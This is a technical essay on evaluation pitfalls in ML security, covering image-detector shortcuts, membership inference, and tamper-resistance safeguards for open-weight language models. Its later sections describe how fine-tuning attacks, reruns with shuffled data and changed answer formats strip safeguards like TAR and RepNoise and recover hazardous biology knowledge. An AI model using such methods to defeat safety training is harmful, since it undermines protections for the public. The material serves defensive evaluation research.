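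Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured accuracy on new sources, not resistance to an attacker, so their experiments don't show that any particular defence is worthless. But Aerni and colleagues found a similar result for privacy defences in 2024, when a well-tuned older method beat five newer ones. Most of the backdoor defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed have no clear rule for choosing settings, so they are unfinished by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's standard.

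## How properties of a dataset can produce a good result

Even a carefully tuned defence can get a good result because of properties of the dataset. The risk is greatest for detectors, which have to separate two groups of inputs, such as attacked and ordinary images. If the groups also differ in some way unrelated to the attack, a detector can score well by using that difference, and readers can't tell from the score alone whether it did.

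### Adversarial examples on digits and photographs

By 2017, several research groups had turned from trying to classify adversarial examples correctly to detecting and rejecting them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of these detectors on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In their simplest test, the attacker didn't know about the detector.

| What the detector examines | Result on MNIST | Result on CIFAR-10 |
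|---|---|---|
| Patterns of pixels | Detects the attack | Finds no difference |
| Similarity to training images | Detects the attack | Fails |
| Whatever a retrained network learns | Detects about 98% | Detects 70%, with 40% false alarms |
| Stability of the network's answer | Detects 75% | Detects 95% |

The first detector uses principal component analysis, which represents an image as a mixture of patterns, ordered by how much the training images vary along each one. Its developers had noticed that the last patterns contribute more to adversarial examples than to ordinary images. Carlini and Wagner saw the same on MNIST and traced it to the images' blank borders. MNIST's creators centred each digit on a larger grid, so pixels near the edge are almost always exactly zero. The last 74 of the 784 patterns consist mainly of these edge pixels and account for almost none of the variation in the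 training images. An attack usually changes the edge pixels slightly, and even a tiny change is easy to detect when the pixels are normally zero. The photographs in CIFAR-10 have no such border, and the difference disappeared on that dataset.

The second detector takes an image's features from the network's last hidden layer and flags the image if few training images in the predicted class have features close to them. On CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial examples looked more typical of their new class than the original images did of theirs, so no threshold could have made the method work. Carlini and Wagner think it did better on MNIST because it works much like a nearest-neighbour classifier, and earlier research had found that similar classifiers resist attacks on MNIST. It probably also helps that handwritten 7s look much alike, whereas photographs of trucks differ in angle, colour and background,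 which makes it easier for an adversarial example to pass as normal.

The third row covers two detectors whose developers trained networks on adversarial examples and never claimed success on CIFAR-10. Their 40% false alarm rate makes them useless on that dataset. If 100 of 10,000 images were adversarial, such a detector would flag 70 of them along with 3,960 ordinary images.

The last detector randomly switches off parts of the network and checks whether the answer changes. It worked better on CIFAR-10, so MNIST doesn't flatter every method. (Attacks designed for each detector got past all ten, including this one.)

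These detectors are now mostly of historical interest, but the advice that came with them has lasted better. Carlini and Wagner recommended testing on more than MNIST and reporting how many attacks a detector catches at a fixed, low false alarm rate. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published a checklist of common evaluation flaws. They planned to keep updating it and warned readers not to follow it blindly. Abad and colleagues' survey found that testing on several datasets has become normal for backdoor defences, though the datasets are often small.

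### Photographs saved as JPEG, fakes saved as PNG

Detectors of AI-generated images have a similar problem. Here the attack is to pass off a generated picture as a photograph, and the unrelated difference is often how people saved the files. JPEG compression discards fine detail and leaves faint traces, while PNG keeps every pixel exactly.

In *Fake or JPEG?* (2024), Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues examined GenImage, a large dataset that combines ImageNet photographs with images from eight generators. The photographs are JPEG files of many sizes, most of them saved at quality 96 out of 100. The generated images are PNG files, and each generator produces only one size. Five other common datasets had similar differences in format.

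To see whether detectors had learned to recognise JPEG files, Grommelt and colleagues compressed generated images. The detectors then classified many more of them as real, even at quality 95. Compression might have caused this by erasing the traces of generation, so the team also compressed real photographs of faces, which had been PNG files and contained no such traces. The detector trained on Midjourney images classified 80.45% of the uncompressed photographs as real, 94.84% after compression at quality 95, and 100% at quality 60.

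Detectors could also use image size to tell photographs from generated images. They resize every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, which leaves different traces depending on the original size. After Grommelt and colleagues equalised the compression, detectors misclassified photographs more often when these were close in size to the generated images used in training. The detector trained on BigGAN's 128-by-128-pixel images classified most photographs correctly except the very small ones.

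The team then retrained the detectors on data without these differences. The table shows a standard network's average accuracy across generators, including some not used in training. Guessing would give about 50%.

| What the classes shared in the new training data | Test images | Accuracy with original training data | Accuracy with new training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality | Compressed at quality 95 | 53.91% | 67.17% |
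| JPEG quality | Compressed at quality 80 | 50.62% | 59.37% |
| JPEG quality | Compressed at quality 60 | 50.58% | 55.07% |
| JPEG quality and approximate size | Full validation sets | 71.68% | 82.74% |

Accuracy improved even though matching the sizes cut the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000. A second type of network gained almost 12 points from the same change. A detector that has learned to rely on file history fails when that history changes, so removing this shortcut can help it generalise.

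One result got worse after the team matched the image sizes, and it is the best evidence that the dataset had inflated some scores. Detectors trained on Stable Diffusion images had done very well on images from another generator, Wukong, but their accuracy on those images fell by about 7 points. Both generators produce images of 512 by 512 pixels, so the detectors had probably relied partly on the shared size.

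In the last row of the table, the team compressed PNG test images at quality 96 for the new detectors but probably left them uncompressed for the old ones. This mismatch is unlikely to explain the gain, because the old detectors did much worse on compressed images.

*A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues, 2024) reports that forensics researchers have known about such problems since at least 2013, when they noticed that the forged and untouched images in one dataset had different JPEG qualities. Guillaro and colleagues avoid the mismatch by having a generator redraw each real photograph, so that every fake has the same content as a real image. They also add versions with some objects replaced.

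An existing detector called RINE reached 65.0% accuracy when trained on its usual data, from a generator called ProGAN, and 83.2% when trained on Guillaro and colleagues' new data. It reached 75.7% when trained on images from a diffusion model, the broad type of generator they used, but without their pairing. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from the more modern generator.

### The equal-processing test

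The remedy suggests a general test, which is to give both classes the same format and processing and then measure how well the detector still performs. On MNIST, for example, a tester could set the edge pixels to zero in every image, attacked or not. For generated images, the tester could give all the files the same size and save them with the same settings.

Processing only one class can create a new shortcut. This happened in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, in which Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) built a detector for fake photographs in marketplace reviews, such as a picture of a damaged product submitted for a refund. Their real photographs were WebP files, because the hosting service had converted them, and their generated images were JPEG files. They scored the detector with PR-AUC, which is 1 for a perfect detector and would be about 0.09 here for guessing.

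The first detector scored 0.9999, but its score fell to 0.7254 when the team re-saved the generated test images as WebP. The same conversion changed the scores of five public detectors by at most 0.07, which suggests that it didn't destroy the evidence that the images were generated, although those detectors were weak to begin with.

The team's first repair was to re-save the generated training images as WebP and retrain. The table compares this with processing both classes.

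| Training images | Score on test images processed in the same way | Score on test files as collected |
|---|---|---|
| As collected | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| Only generated images re-saved | 0.998 | 0.680 |
| Both classes resized and re-saved | 0.984 | 0.892 |

Kuturin and colleagues' first repair seemed almost perfect until they tested it on the original files, where one version gave the typical fake a 0.0004 probability of being generated. That version had learned to recognise their conversion software. Giving both classes the same final conversion fixed most of the problem, and repeated runs show that the improvement came from the conversion rather than from a change they had made to the detector's features.

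Even so, converting all the files the same way at the end doesn't erase the effects of earlier processing. After this conversion, 44 simple pixel statistics still separated the classes with a score of 0.7145, compared with 0.254 for guessing. Some of that separation may come from real traces of generation, but Kuturin and colleagues treat it as a sign that the files' history is still partly visible.

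A tester also has to decide whether to retrain the detector. Processing only the test images shows how much an existing detector relies on properties of the files. Processing the training images as well shows whether a detector could learn to rely on something better. The first detector's score fell to 0.7254, but retraining raised it to 0.984, so the lower score was not the best a detector could achieve on processed images.

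### Separating the shortcut from the damage

Resizing and compressing real and generated images in the same way can lower a detector's score by removing a shortcut, but it may also weaken the traces of generation that the detector is meant to find. Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, found a way to separate these two effects on Chameleon, a benchmark of images collected from the web.

All 14,863 real images in Chameleon are exactly 500 pixels wide, but only one of the 11,170 generated images is. Labelling every image of any other width "generated" therefore catches 99.99% of the fakes with no false alarms, using width alone. Pandey made two new versions of the fakes. In one, each fake has the dimensions of a randomly chosen real image. In the other, each fake goes through the same amount of resizing and the same compression but keeps its own shape, so its size still identifies it as generated.

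A detector called SimLBR caught 84.0% of the original fakes and 75.8% of the size-matched ones, at a 5% false alarm rate. Of the 8.2 points lost, 5.8 came from the processing and 2.4 from removing the size difference. The 2.4 may be too high, because matching the shapes meant cropping away part of each fake. The flaw in the benchmark was very large, but SimLBR hardly relied on it, probably because it first resizes every image to the same square.

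There may also be no neutral way to match the real files to the generated ones. In the Synthbuster benchmark, the real photographs are more than 4,000 pixels wide and the generated images are much smaller. Pandey compared SimLBR with a new detector trained only on real photographs and copies of them made by part of an image generator. The new detector scored 4.4 points higher than SimLBR when Pandey shrank the photographs to match, but 9.7 points lower when Pandey cropped them instead. Shrinking a photograph changes its fine texture, while cropping keeps the texture but removes most of the scene. Pandey suggests building benchmarks from photographs that are already the right size. Until those exist, testers can report results for both shrinking and cropping.

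In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, Zhou and Wang (2026) re-saved all their GenImage test images as JPEG at quality 95. AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random fake as more suspicious than a random photograph, changed by no more than 0.01 for any of the four methods they checked. None of these methods had trained on GenImage's fakes, so they could not have learned how its real and fake files differed.

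The mismatch still distorted Zhou and Wang's robustness results. One method had appeared to improve as compression got heavier, with AUROC rising from 0.740 to 0.762. After the equal re-saving, the rise was half as large, and nearly all of it came from one generator.

### Recent benchmarks

Many newer benchmarks equalise some of the processing applied to real and fake images. *So-Fake* (2025) includes a copy of its test set in which every image has a long side of 1,024 pixels and the same JPEG quality. *SciFigDetect* (2026), a collection of scientific figures, converts every image to PNG and resizes each fake to match its real counterpart. But in one dataset that *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes, the JPEG settings in the file header are still enough to separate real from generated faces. A detector scored 0.9961 out of 1 on that dataset, and nobody knows how much of the score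 comes from detecting signs of generation.

*AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 published detectors on 126,600 images from 26 recent generators and as many real images, all re-saved as JPEG with their metadata removed. Most detectors scored close to 50%, and the best reached 55.4%. Many classified almost every image as real. AIDE, for example, correctly identified 99.3% of the real images but only 0.1% of the fakes.

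The generators are also newer than the ones these detectors trained on, so the figures don't show how much of the failure comes from file format. After training on a small part of the benchmark, AIDE reached 87.1%, and Ding and colleagues' detector reached 88.5%, the best result. Detectors can therefore still identify recent fakes when all the files have the same final format, at least if they have trained on examples from the same generators. Re-saving all the files in the same way may also leave traces of how they were saved before, as it did for Kuturin and colleagues.

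There is independent evidence that image generation leaves traces of its own. *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) compares real images with copies of them that have passed through part of an image generator. The copies have unusually strong detail at the highest frequencies, and this excess remains visible after JPEG compression at quality 60.

### When file format is a fair signal

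Using file format to detect fakes is sometimes reasonable. On the marketplace files as collected, the uncorrected detector scored 0.9999 and the repaired one 0.892. If every future fake arrived as a JPEG file and every real photograph as WebP, the uncorrected detector would be the better choice. Kuturin and colleagues consider the original files the decisive test because they expect a detector in use to receive files in that form.

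A forger, however, can change a file's format in seconds by re-saving it. Format is a safer signal when nobody has a reason to disguise it, such as when a researcher estimates how many pictures in an old archive came from a generator that always saved PNG files. Even honest users can remove the signal by accident. Guillaro and colleagues followed real and fake viral images and found that most of the detectors they compared fell below 70% accuracy within a day of the first post, as people shared new copies.

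The hosting service had already converted the real photographs in the marketplace test to WebP, but a photograph straight from a customer's phone would not have been converted. A score of 0.9999 can support the claim that a detector distinguishes between unaltered files made by ten named generators and photographs that this service has converted. To claim that it recognises AI-generated photographs in general, its developers would need to show that it still works when both kinds of file have been processed in the same way.

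## How the settings of the attack change the result

A test can overrate a defence if the attack is weak, even when the data are suitable and both models use the same pipeline. Carlini and Wagner, for instance, designed attacks for the ten detectors they tested and got past even the one that had worked well on photographs. Research on membership inference and on safeguards in published language models only partly supports the view that badly run attacks are the main fault in defence tests and that mismatched pipelines matter much less.

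### Attacking an augmented model with augmented copies

The simple membership inference attack, which treats a low loss as a sign that a picture was in the training set, works best when the model does much better on training pictures than on new ones. Data augmentation narrows that gap, and the simple attack succeeds less often against models trained with it. Augmentation therefore looked like a privacy defence that also raised accuracy.

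Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Data Augmentation Affect Privacy in Machine Learning?*, challenged this belief. A model trained with augmentation fits many altered copies of each picture, so its loss on any one version is a noisy sign of membership. Their attack makes several copies, measures the loss on each and combines the results. In the simplest version, with losses ℓ₁ to ℓₖ on k copies, the attacker guesses "member" if

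(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₖ)/k < τ,

where τ is a threshold. They also prove that, if training tends to end at weights with a low training loss, the best possible guess depends on the sum of the losses over all the copies.

Averaging the loss over several copies of a picture helps the attacker because it reduces the spread within each group. In an invented example, the loss on one copy averages 1.0 for training pictures and 1.2 for other pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. An attacker who measures one copy and sets the threshold at 1.1 is right about 69% of the time. Averaging ten copies reduces the standard deviation to 0.2/√10, or about 0.063, and the attacker is then right about 94% of the time with the same threshold. Real gains are smaller because some pictures are easier than others, and averaging over copies doesn't remove that difference.

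The strongest version of the attack feeds the losses to a small neural network. The first attempt at this succeeded 63.1% of the time against a wide network called WRN16-8, compared with 68.9% for plain averaging. The order of the copies is meaningless, but the small network treated the first loss in the list differently from the fifth. When Yu and colleagues replaced the list with summary statistics that ignore the order, the success rate rose to 70.1%. If they had stopped at the first attempt, they might have reported that the copies barely helped.

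The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, where guessing would succeed 50% of the time. The old attack uses one loss. Yu and colleagues gave it a fair chance by reporting its best result over the original picture and all the copies.

| Target network | No augmentation, old attack | No augmentation, new attack | With augmentation, old attack | With augmentation, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 83.7% | 83.7% | 82.2% | 91.3% |
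| ResNet110 | 65.4% | 65.6% | 58.8% | 67.1% |
| WRN16-8 | 62.9% | 62.9% | 61.9% | 70.1% |

The effect of augmentation, E (the fall in attack success), is 6.6 points for ResNet110 under the old attack and −1.5 points under the new one. For WRN16-8, E is 1.0 points under the old attack and −7.2 under the new one. Augmentation is therefore a mild defence under the old attack but increases leakage under the new one, although the dataset, the networks and the rest of the training recipe stay the same. A tester who matched the pipelines perfectly but kept the old attack would have wrongly concluded that augmentation reduces leakage.

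Each figure comes from 5,000 guesses, so its standard error is at most about 0.7 points. The reversal for ResNet110 could therefore be chance, but the one for WRN16-8 is far too large to be. The conditions also favoured the attack, because each picture had a fixed set of copies (ten for the two larger networks) and the attacker used the same number. Every attack became less successful as the number of copies grew. Ordinary training draws new random crops in every epoch, so it may leak less.

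*Membership-Doctor* (2022) found that augmentation does protect privacy. On CIFAR-100, the attack was 97.5% accurate against a model trained without augmentation. Its accuracy was 89.3% with simple augmentation and 71.0% with random augmentation, even though the attacker used augmented copies. The unaugmented model leaked almost everything, so augmentation had much more leakage to prevent than in Yu and colleagues' tests. The two studies also used different attacks and training setups. Their results differ on whether augmentation helps overall, but in both, the attack was stronger when it used the augmented copies.

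The best attack can also change with the training recipe. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) examines attackers who see only a model's predicted label, not its confidence. An attack based on augmented copies of an input did worse than attacks that could see the confidence when the models were trained without augmentation, but it beat all the others when they were trained with it. A tester who chose the strongest attack on the undefended model and reused it on the defended one would therefore have used the wrong attack. To measure E fairly, the tester has to let the attacker choose again for each model.

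### Stronger attacks on privacy defences

Aerni and colleagues tested five methods that, unlike augmentation, were designed to protect privacy. All had at least 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The tests found about ten times as much leakage as a standard evaluation had shown, and the ranking of the five methods changed completely.

Part of the difference comes from a better attack. The team started from LiRA, in which the attacker trains many models, some with a particular record and some without. The attacker fits a bell curve to each group's scores on the record and checks which curve better explains the victim model's score. This sets a separate standard for each record, which matters because a model can have a high loss on a difficult picture even after training on it. If the victim model was trained with augmentation, the attacker can also query it with several augmented copies of the record,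 much as Yu and colleagues did.

The team then adapted LiRA to each defence. Some privacy defences change the model's loss in a way that defeats standard attacks but leaves the information recoverable by other means. A tester who uses only a standard attack will wrongly conclude that these defences protect the information.

The other part of the difference comes from scoring. Suppose an attacker identifies 1% of the training records with certainty and guesses about the rest. On a test with equal numbers of training records and other records, the attacker's accuracy is only 50.25%, barely better than guessing. Researchers therefore began to report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, which is the share of training records the attacker identifies while mislabelling very few other records as training records.

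Aerni and colleagues show that even this measure can miss a complete failure. They imagine a "defence" that announces whether one particular person's record was in the training data and reveals nothing about anyone else. For a dataset D, any attack on it satisfies

true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + 1/|D|,

where |D| is the number of records in the evaluation. With 50,000 records, the attack can beat guessing by at most 0.002 percentage points, so the defence appears almost perfect. Adding more records would make it look better still, while that one person would have no privacy at all.

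Scoring only the most vulnerable records avoids this. Finding those records in a large dataset takes a lot of computation, so the team inserted artificial records, called canaries, designed to be about as vulnerable as the worst real ones.

The tenfold difference therefore comes from both an adapted attack and a new choice of records to score, so weak attacks can't explain all of it. Scoring and the tuning of the baseline are both part of the evaluation pipeline. A stronger attack alone would have shown that the five defences leaked, but not that a well-tuned DP-SGD outperformed them.

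### Running the same attack again

Language-model safeguards are a simpler case because the attacker doesn't need a new idea. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, the safeguard whose average over 28 attacks hid its failures against LoRA. The paper's conclusion describes TAR as the first method to hold up under the paper's own red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break it). Qi and colleagues reran some of those tests on the main version of TAR, which is meant to remove knowledge useful for making biological weapons.

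They measured that knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, so guessing gives about 25%. They kept the developers' code and attack settings but shuffled the training data, which the original code did not do. They ran each of three attacks five times.

| Test of TAR | Score on hazardous biology questions |
|---|---|
| Protected model before any attack | About 25% |
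| Published results after three attacks | Attack failed in two cases, about 45% in the third |
| Worst of five reruns in random order | Above 60% for all three attacks |

The published results fell within the range of the reruns, so the developers had reported real results. But in the worst runs, the model's score was close to that of the original model without the safeguard.

Qi and colleagues found the same problem with RepNoise, which trains a model so that its internal representations of harmful questions resemble random noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after further training on harmful data. Qi and colleagues reproduced the published results when they did not shuffle the data. When they shuffled it, the worst of five runs was about as harmful as the undefended model in two of the three settings tested.

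They also replaced the developers' training code with a widely used library, which made the attacks on both safeguards more consistent and generally more successful. For TAR, they then studied why some of the original attacks had failed and used what they learned to design a new one. The new attack recovered most of the hazardous-knowledge score much more reliably than the attack it was based on.

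Matching the pipelines would not have exposed any of this. A tester could run the same attack, with the data in the same fixed order, on models with and without the defence. The comparison would be fair, but it would show only the result for that order.

### What repetition does to a success rate

If an attack succeeds with probability s in each independent run, the chance of at least one success in n runs is

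1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

An attack that works 20% of the time has an 80% chance of failing if a tester runs it only once. The probability that it succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, in five runs and about 89% in ten.

A few failed attacks are weak evidence that a defence works. By the same formula, an attack that works 45% of the time has a 5% chance of failing five times in a row, so five failures can't rule out a 45% success rate at the usual 95% confidence level. To rule out a rate above 10%, a tester needs 29 failures in a row. In the original RepNoise test, the developers had removed randomness from both the training and the model's answers, so running it 29 times would have given the same result each time and no more information than one run.

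The best run matters more than the average run if the attacker can try again. Someone with a copy of a published model can attack it repeatedly, check the answers and keep the attempt that works. Someone who poisons a dataset usually can't make the victim retrain until the backdoor appears, so the average success rate describes that attack better. The spread between runs still helps a victim judge how bad an unlucky outcome could be.

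A safeguard that cuts an attack's success rate from 100% to 20% has some value, because the attacker then needs five attempts on average. But five attempts at an easy attack still take little effort, and a claim that a model resists tampering implies much more than a fivefold increase in effort.

Taking the worst result for the defence from several runs can also make an attack look stronger than it is, just as choosing the best checkpoint makes a defence look stronger. This could explain a difference of two or three percentage points, but not a rise from 25% to over 60%.

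### Changing how the model answers

Sometimes a safeguard appears to fail before anyone attacks it. Qi and colleagues tested an early version of TAR on the hazardous biology questions in two ways. The standard method presents each question as plain text and takes as the answer whichever of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability of coming next. By this measure, the model scored about 25%, the score expected from random guessing.

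They then presented the same questions in the format the model uses for conversations. The model tended to write full sentences that didn't begin with an option letter, so people or another language model had to read each answer and decide which option it meant. The score rose to more than 45%, with no further training. Both the format and the method of reading answers had changed, so the increase can't be attributed to either one alone. Still, the model could clearly answer more of the questions correctly than the standard test had suggested.

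Testing the protected and unprotected models with the same pipeline wouldn't necessarily reveal this either. The standard multiple-choice test measures the protected model badly because a model that knows the answer but has trouble naming the right letter gets the same score as one that doesn't know the answer.

Qi and colleagues similarly question the word "unlearning". When they trained the protected models further on data without the restricted material, much of the lost ability returned. The new data couldn't have supplied that material, so some of it must have remained in the weights. A low score after a safeguard is added therefore doesn't show that any of the material has been removed.

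TAR's developers later released a revised version. According to Qi and colleagues, the developers explained that the first version's harmless training data, meant to preserve ordinary abilities, had accidentally included a lot of biology. In the revised version, changing the format no longer raised the score, but the model often gave nonsensical answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

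To measure this, Qi and colleagues wrote 100 harmless biology questions and calculated the perplexity of the answers. Perplexity is higher when the text is less predictable to another language model. They also ran a wider range of ability and safety tests.

| Measure | No safeguard | First version of TAR | Revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of answers to harmless biology questions | 3.8 | 5.0 | 16.4 |
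| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| Mathematics word problems (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |

A tester who checked only MMLU would report a loss of about ten points and miss the near-total loss on mathematics. Surprisingly, both versions also answered more harmful requests of other kinds than the original model did (last row). Qi and colleagues suggest that training the model to lose one kind of knowledge may have also undone some of its earlier training to refuse. A tester can detect all of these side effects by comparing the models on more than one kind of task before any attack.

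### Safeguards against tuned attacks

The tests of TAR and RepNoise cover two safeguards, and developers of other safeguards have used different attacks and scores. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, developers often report that a safeguard survives thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, but the best safeguards last only several hundred steps when outside teams test them.

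Hossain and colleagues tested nine attacks on 21 models in their February 2026 benchmark. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, depending on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. After the search over attack settings, every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. One type of attack produced the highest score on 14 of the models, so a tester who used only that type would have missed the worst result on the other seven.

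The limit on lost ability made a large difference. When the search looked only for harmful answers, one model's score on the general-ability test fell from 59% to 18%. An attack can therefore be too destructive to give a realistic result, as well as too weak. The limit is somewhat noisy because the team checked ability on 560 questions. For a model that starts at 45%, the limit allows a fall of 4.5 points, but each measurement has a standard error of about two points, so chance will sometimes decide whether a borderline attack counts.

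The 21 models include five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, that developers had released with safeguards already added. Most did little better than the unprotected model, whose worst score was 0.88 (lower is better). One of them, CRL, reached 0.87. TAR did best, at about 0.76, but scored only 18% on general ability before any attack, compared with about 45% for the unprotected model. Some of this loss came from the scoring, because TAR failed to give a letter in 22% of its answers. When another language model marked the answers by meaning, TAR's score rose to 24%, still far below the unprotected model's.

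CRL did help against accidental damage. After further training on harmless data, the model protected with CRL had an average harmfulness of 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the unprotected model. A developer worried about careless users might reasonably adopt CRL, although it offers almost no protection against a deliberate attacker.

The team also added seven safeguards to each of three models, using the published default settings. The table shows what remained after tuned attacks.

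| Safeguard | Harmfulness, averaged over malicious attacks | General ability before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD | Within 0.04 of the unprotected model on two of the three models | No collapse reported |
| TAR | Down from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model, no effect on the other two | Not singled out in this test |
| CTRL and T-Vaccine | Still at least 0.70 on the Llama models | Down from 38–46% to 7–9% on the Llama models |

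CTRL, a defence that rewrites the safety-training data, shows why researchers still need a matched baseline. Hossain and colleagues trained a model on the same mixture of data without the rewriting step, and it did just as badly on the ability test as the model trained with CTRL. The collapse in ability therefore seems to come from the data or training settings, not from the rewriting. A comparison with the original model alone would have made CTRL look responsible.

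When the team tuned two safeguards, the benefit against the weakened attack depended on the model. With Booster, harmfulness after that attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. Against a full-strength attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 for every version of the two safeguards, tuned or not. A paper that reported only the 0.07 could present Booster as a great success, although that number is correct only for a weak attacker and that particular model.

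Size alone didn't protect a model. In smaller searches on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, harmfulness still reached 0.86 to 0.93. All the main results use one harmfulness measure, which correlates only moderately with the three others the team checked. A different measure might change the order of safeguards with similar scores, but it probably wouldn't make a safeguard with a final harmfulness score of 0.87 look strong.

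### A score for the whole attack

Testing a model only before and after an attack can't show whether the safeguard failed at once or held for most of the way. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, therefore check each model repeatedly while the attack is running. At each point t, they calculate

TRS(t) = Safety(t) × Capability(t).

Safety is the share of hazardous biology questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The tamper resistance integral combines the scores over the whole attack into one figure. It multiplies safety by capability so that a broken model can't score well. If a model can't answer anything, its safety is 1 but its capability is 0, so the product is 0.

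Of the four Llama models with about 8 billion parameters, the one with latent adversarial training (LAT), which disturbs the model's internal states during training, scored highest at 0.321. The unprotected model scored 0.316, and the model with representation rerouting, which disrupts internal representations of harmful material, scored 0.297. TAR scored lowest, at 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text.

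TAR's rank here is almost the opposite of its rank in Hossain and colleagues' test of released models, where it had the lowest worst-case harmfulness. The two results are compatible because TAR reduces harmful answers partly by damaging the model, and Dahlgren and Muhamed's score penalises that damage while a harmfulness score doesn't. The two teams may also have tested different versions of TAR.

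LAT's lead of 0.005 over the unprotected model means very little. The unprotected model was Llama 3.1, while the protected ones were versions of the older Llama 3, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the safeguard. Dahlgren and Muhamed also found that changing one attack setting moved the unprotected model's score by 0.022, more than four times LAT's lead. They conclude that the rankings are stable, which is reasonable for a gap as large as TAR's but not for one as small as LAT's. Each accuracy figure also comes from only 100 questions.

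The main comparison used fixed attack settings, so its ranking doesn't show how the safeguards would do against an attacker who searched for the best settings. A high score also doesn't always mean that a model resists tampering. A model that gets 60% of the hazardous questions and 75% of the general ones right scores 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 before any attack, and keeps that score if the attack teaches it nothing new. An unprotected model can therefore score about as well as LAT simply because it had little dangerous knowledge left to recover.

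### What a matched pipeline would have caught

The failures in these studies fall on both sides of the dispute, and a few need something other than either remedy.

| Misleading result | Would matching the pipelines expose it? | What exposed it, or would |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation seemed to reduce membership inference | No | An attack that used the augmented copies |
| Five privacy defences seemed to leak little | No | Adapted attacks, scored on the most vulnerable records |
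| The same defences seemed better than DP-SGD | Yes, if it includes equal tuning | A baseline tuned for similar accuracy |
| TAR and RepNoise survived the published attacks | No | The same attacks in random order |
| The early TAR model seemed to know nothing hazardous | No | Another question format and a full reading of the answers |
| TAR seemed to cost about ten points of ability | Yes, if it includes several kinds of task | Tests of mathematics, programming and harmless biology |
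| CTRL seemed to destroy general ability | Yes | The same training without CTRL's own step |
| LAT seemed slightly better than no safeguard | Yes | An unprotected version of the same model |

Most false claims that a defence stops an attacker come from badly run attacks. Perfectly matching the pipelines would have made those results more precise but still wrong. Most errors about a defence's drawbacks, or about whether it beats an alternative, come from mismatched or poorly tuned pipelines, and a stronger attack wouldn't correct them.

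## How to test and report a defence so that these choices are visible

A good test needs a strong attack and a fair comparison, and the procedure below is designed to provide both. Some steps must come before the final experiments, because nobody can choose a setting impartially after seeing which one performs best.

### Four models on every dataset

The first step is to train models on each dataset with and without the defence, in each case both with and without data augmentation. These invented attack success rates are for a backdoor defence on small photographs, with random crops and flips as the augmentation.

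| | No augmentation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90% | 50% |
| Defence | 85% | 45% |

Within each column, the defence lowers attack success by only 5 points. A developer who compares a defended model trained with augmentation to an undefended model trained without it will report a fall from 90% to 45%, but 40 of those 45 points come from crops and flips, which anyone can use without the defence.

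This adds two more kinds of model, each trained as often as the others. If a team can train only one of them, it should be the undefended model with augmentation. Abad and colleagues report that many papers leave out even the rate for the plain undefended model.

A 5-point gain is also hard to measure. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials per figure, and the standard errors for their baseline attacks were 2.7 to 4.6 points. With 100 trials each, the difference between 50% and 45% has a standard error of about 7 points. A tester would need about 800 trials of each model for the gain to be twice its standard error. These calculations apply to attacks on a single target picture, where each trained model produces one success or failure. In a backdoor test, one model produces thousands of results, but they all depend on the same training run, so the number of runs still limits the precision.

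For images, the change made alongside a defence is usually augmentation, but the same comparison works for any other change. For CTRL, the language-model safeguard, the training data changed. If five things changed, testing every on-or-off combination with and without the defence would require 64 model configurations. Changing them one at a time requires 12, but misses effects that appear only when two changes are combined.

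### Adding a dataset that the augmentation doesn't suit

The next invented results are for road signs, with the same crops and flips. Left-turn and right-turn signs each make up 5% of the data.

| Model | Attack success, signs | Clean accuracy, signs | Accuracy on turn signs only | Clean accuracy, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 88% | 98.0% | 98% | 92% |
| Augmentation alone | 54% | 93.2% | 50% | 94% |
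| Defence alone | 80% | 97.0% | 97% | 91% |
| Both | 46% | 92.3% | 50% | 93% |

Augmentation lowers attack success on the signs by 34 points, but it also lowers clean accuracy on them by almost 5 points, and the turn signs account for the whole loss. On photographs, it raises clean accuracy by 2 points. A tester who looked only at the attack-success column would keep the flips and miss the loss of accuracy on signs.

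The fall also happens without the defence, so the defence can't be the cause. Someone who compared only the top and bottom rows would blame the defence for losing 5.7 points of accuracy, but it accounts for about 1. The 54% and 46% come from models that nobody should use, so the tester should drop the flips, or swap the labels of flipped turn signs, and retrain both augmented models.

Abad and colleagues found that clean accuracy was reported for only about 48% of the backdoor defences published at AI conferences and 39% of those at security conferences. They also recommend a no-attack test, which most papers don't discuss. It requires one more set of training runs.

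### When the defence works only with the augmentation

In the photograph example, the defence gains 5 points with or without augmentation. Often the two gains differ. Call the gain without augmentation E₀ and the gain with it E₁. The interaction is

I = E₁ − E₀.

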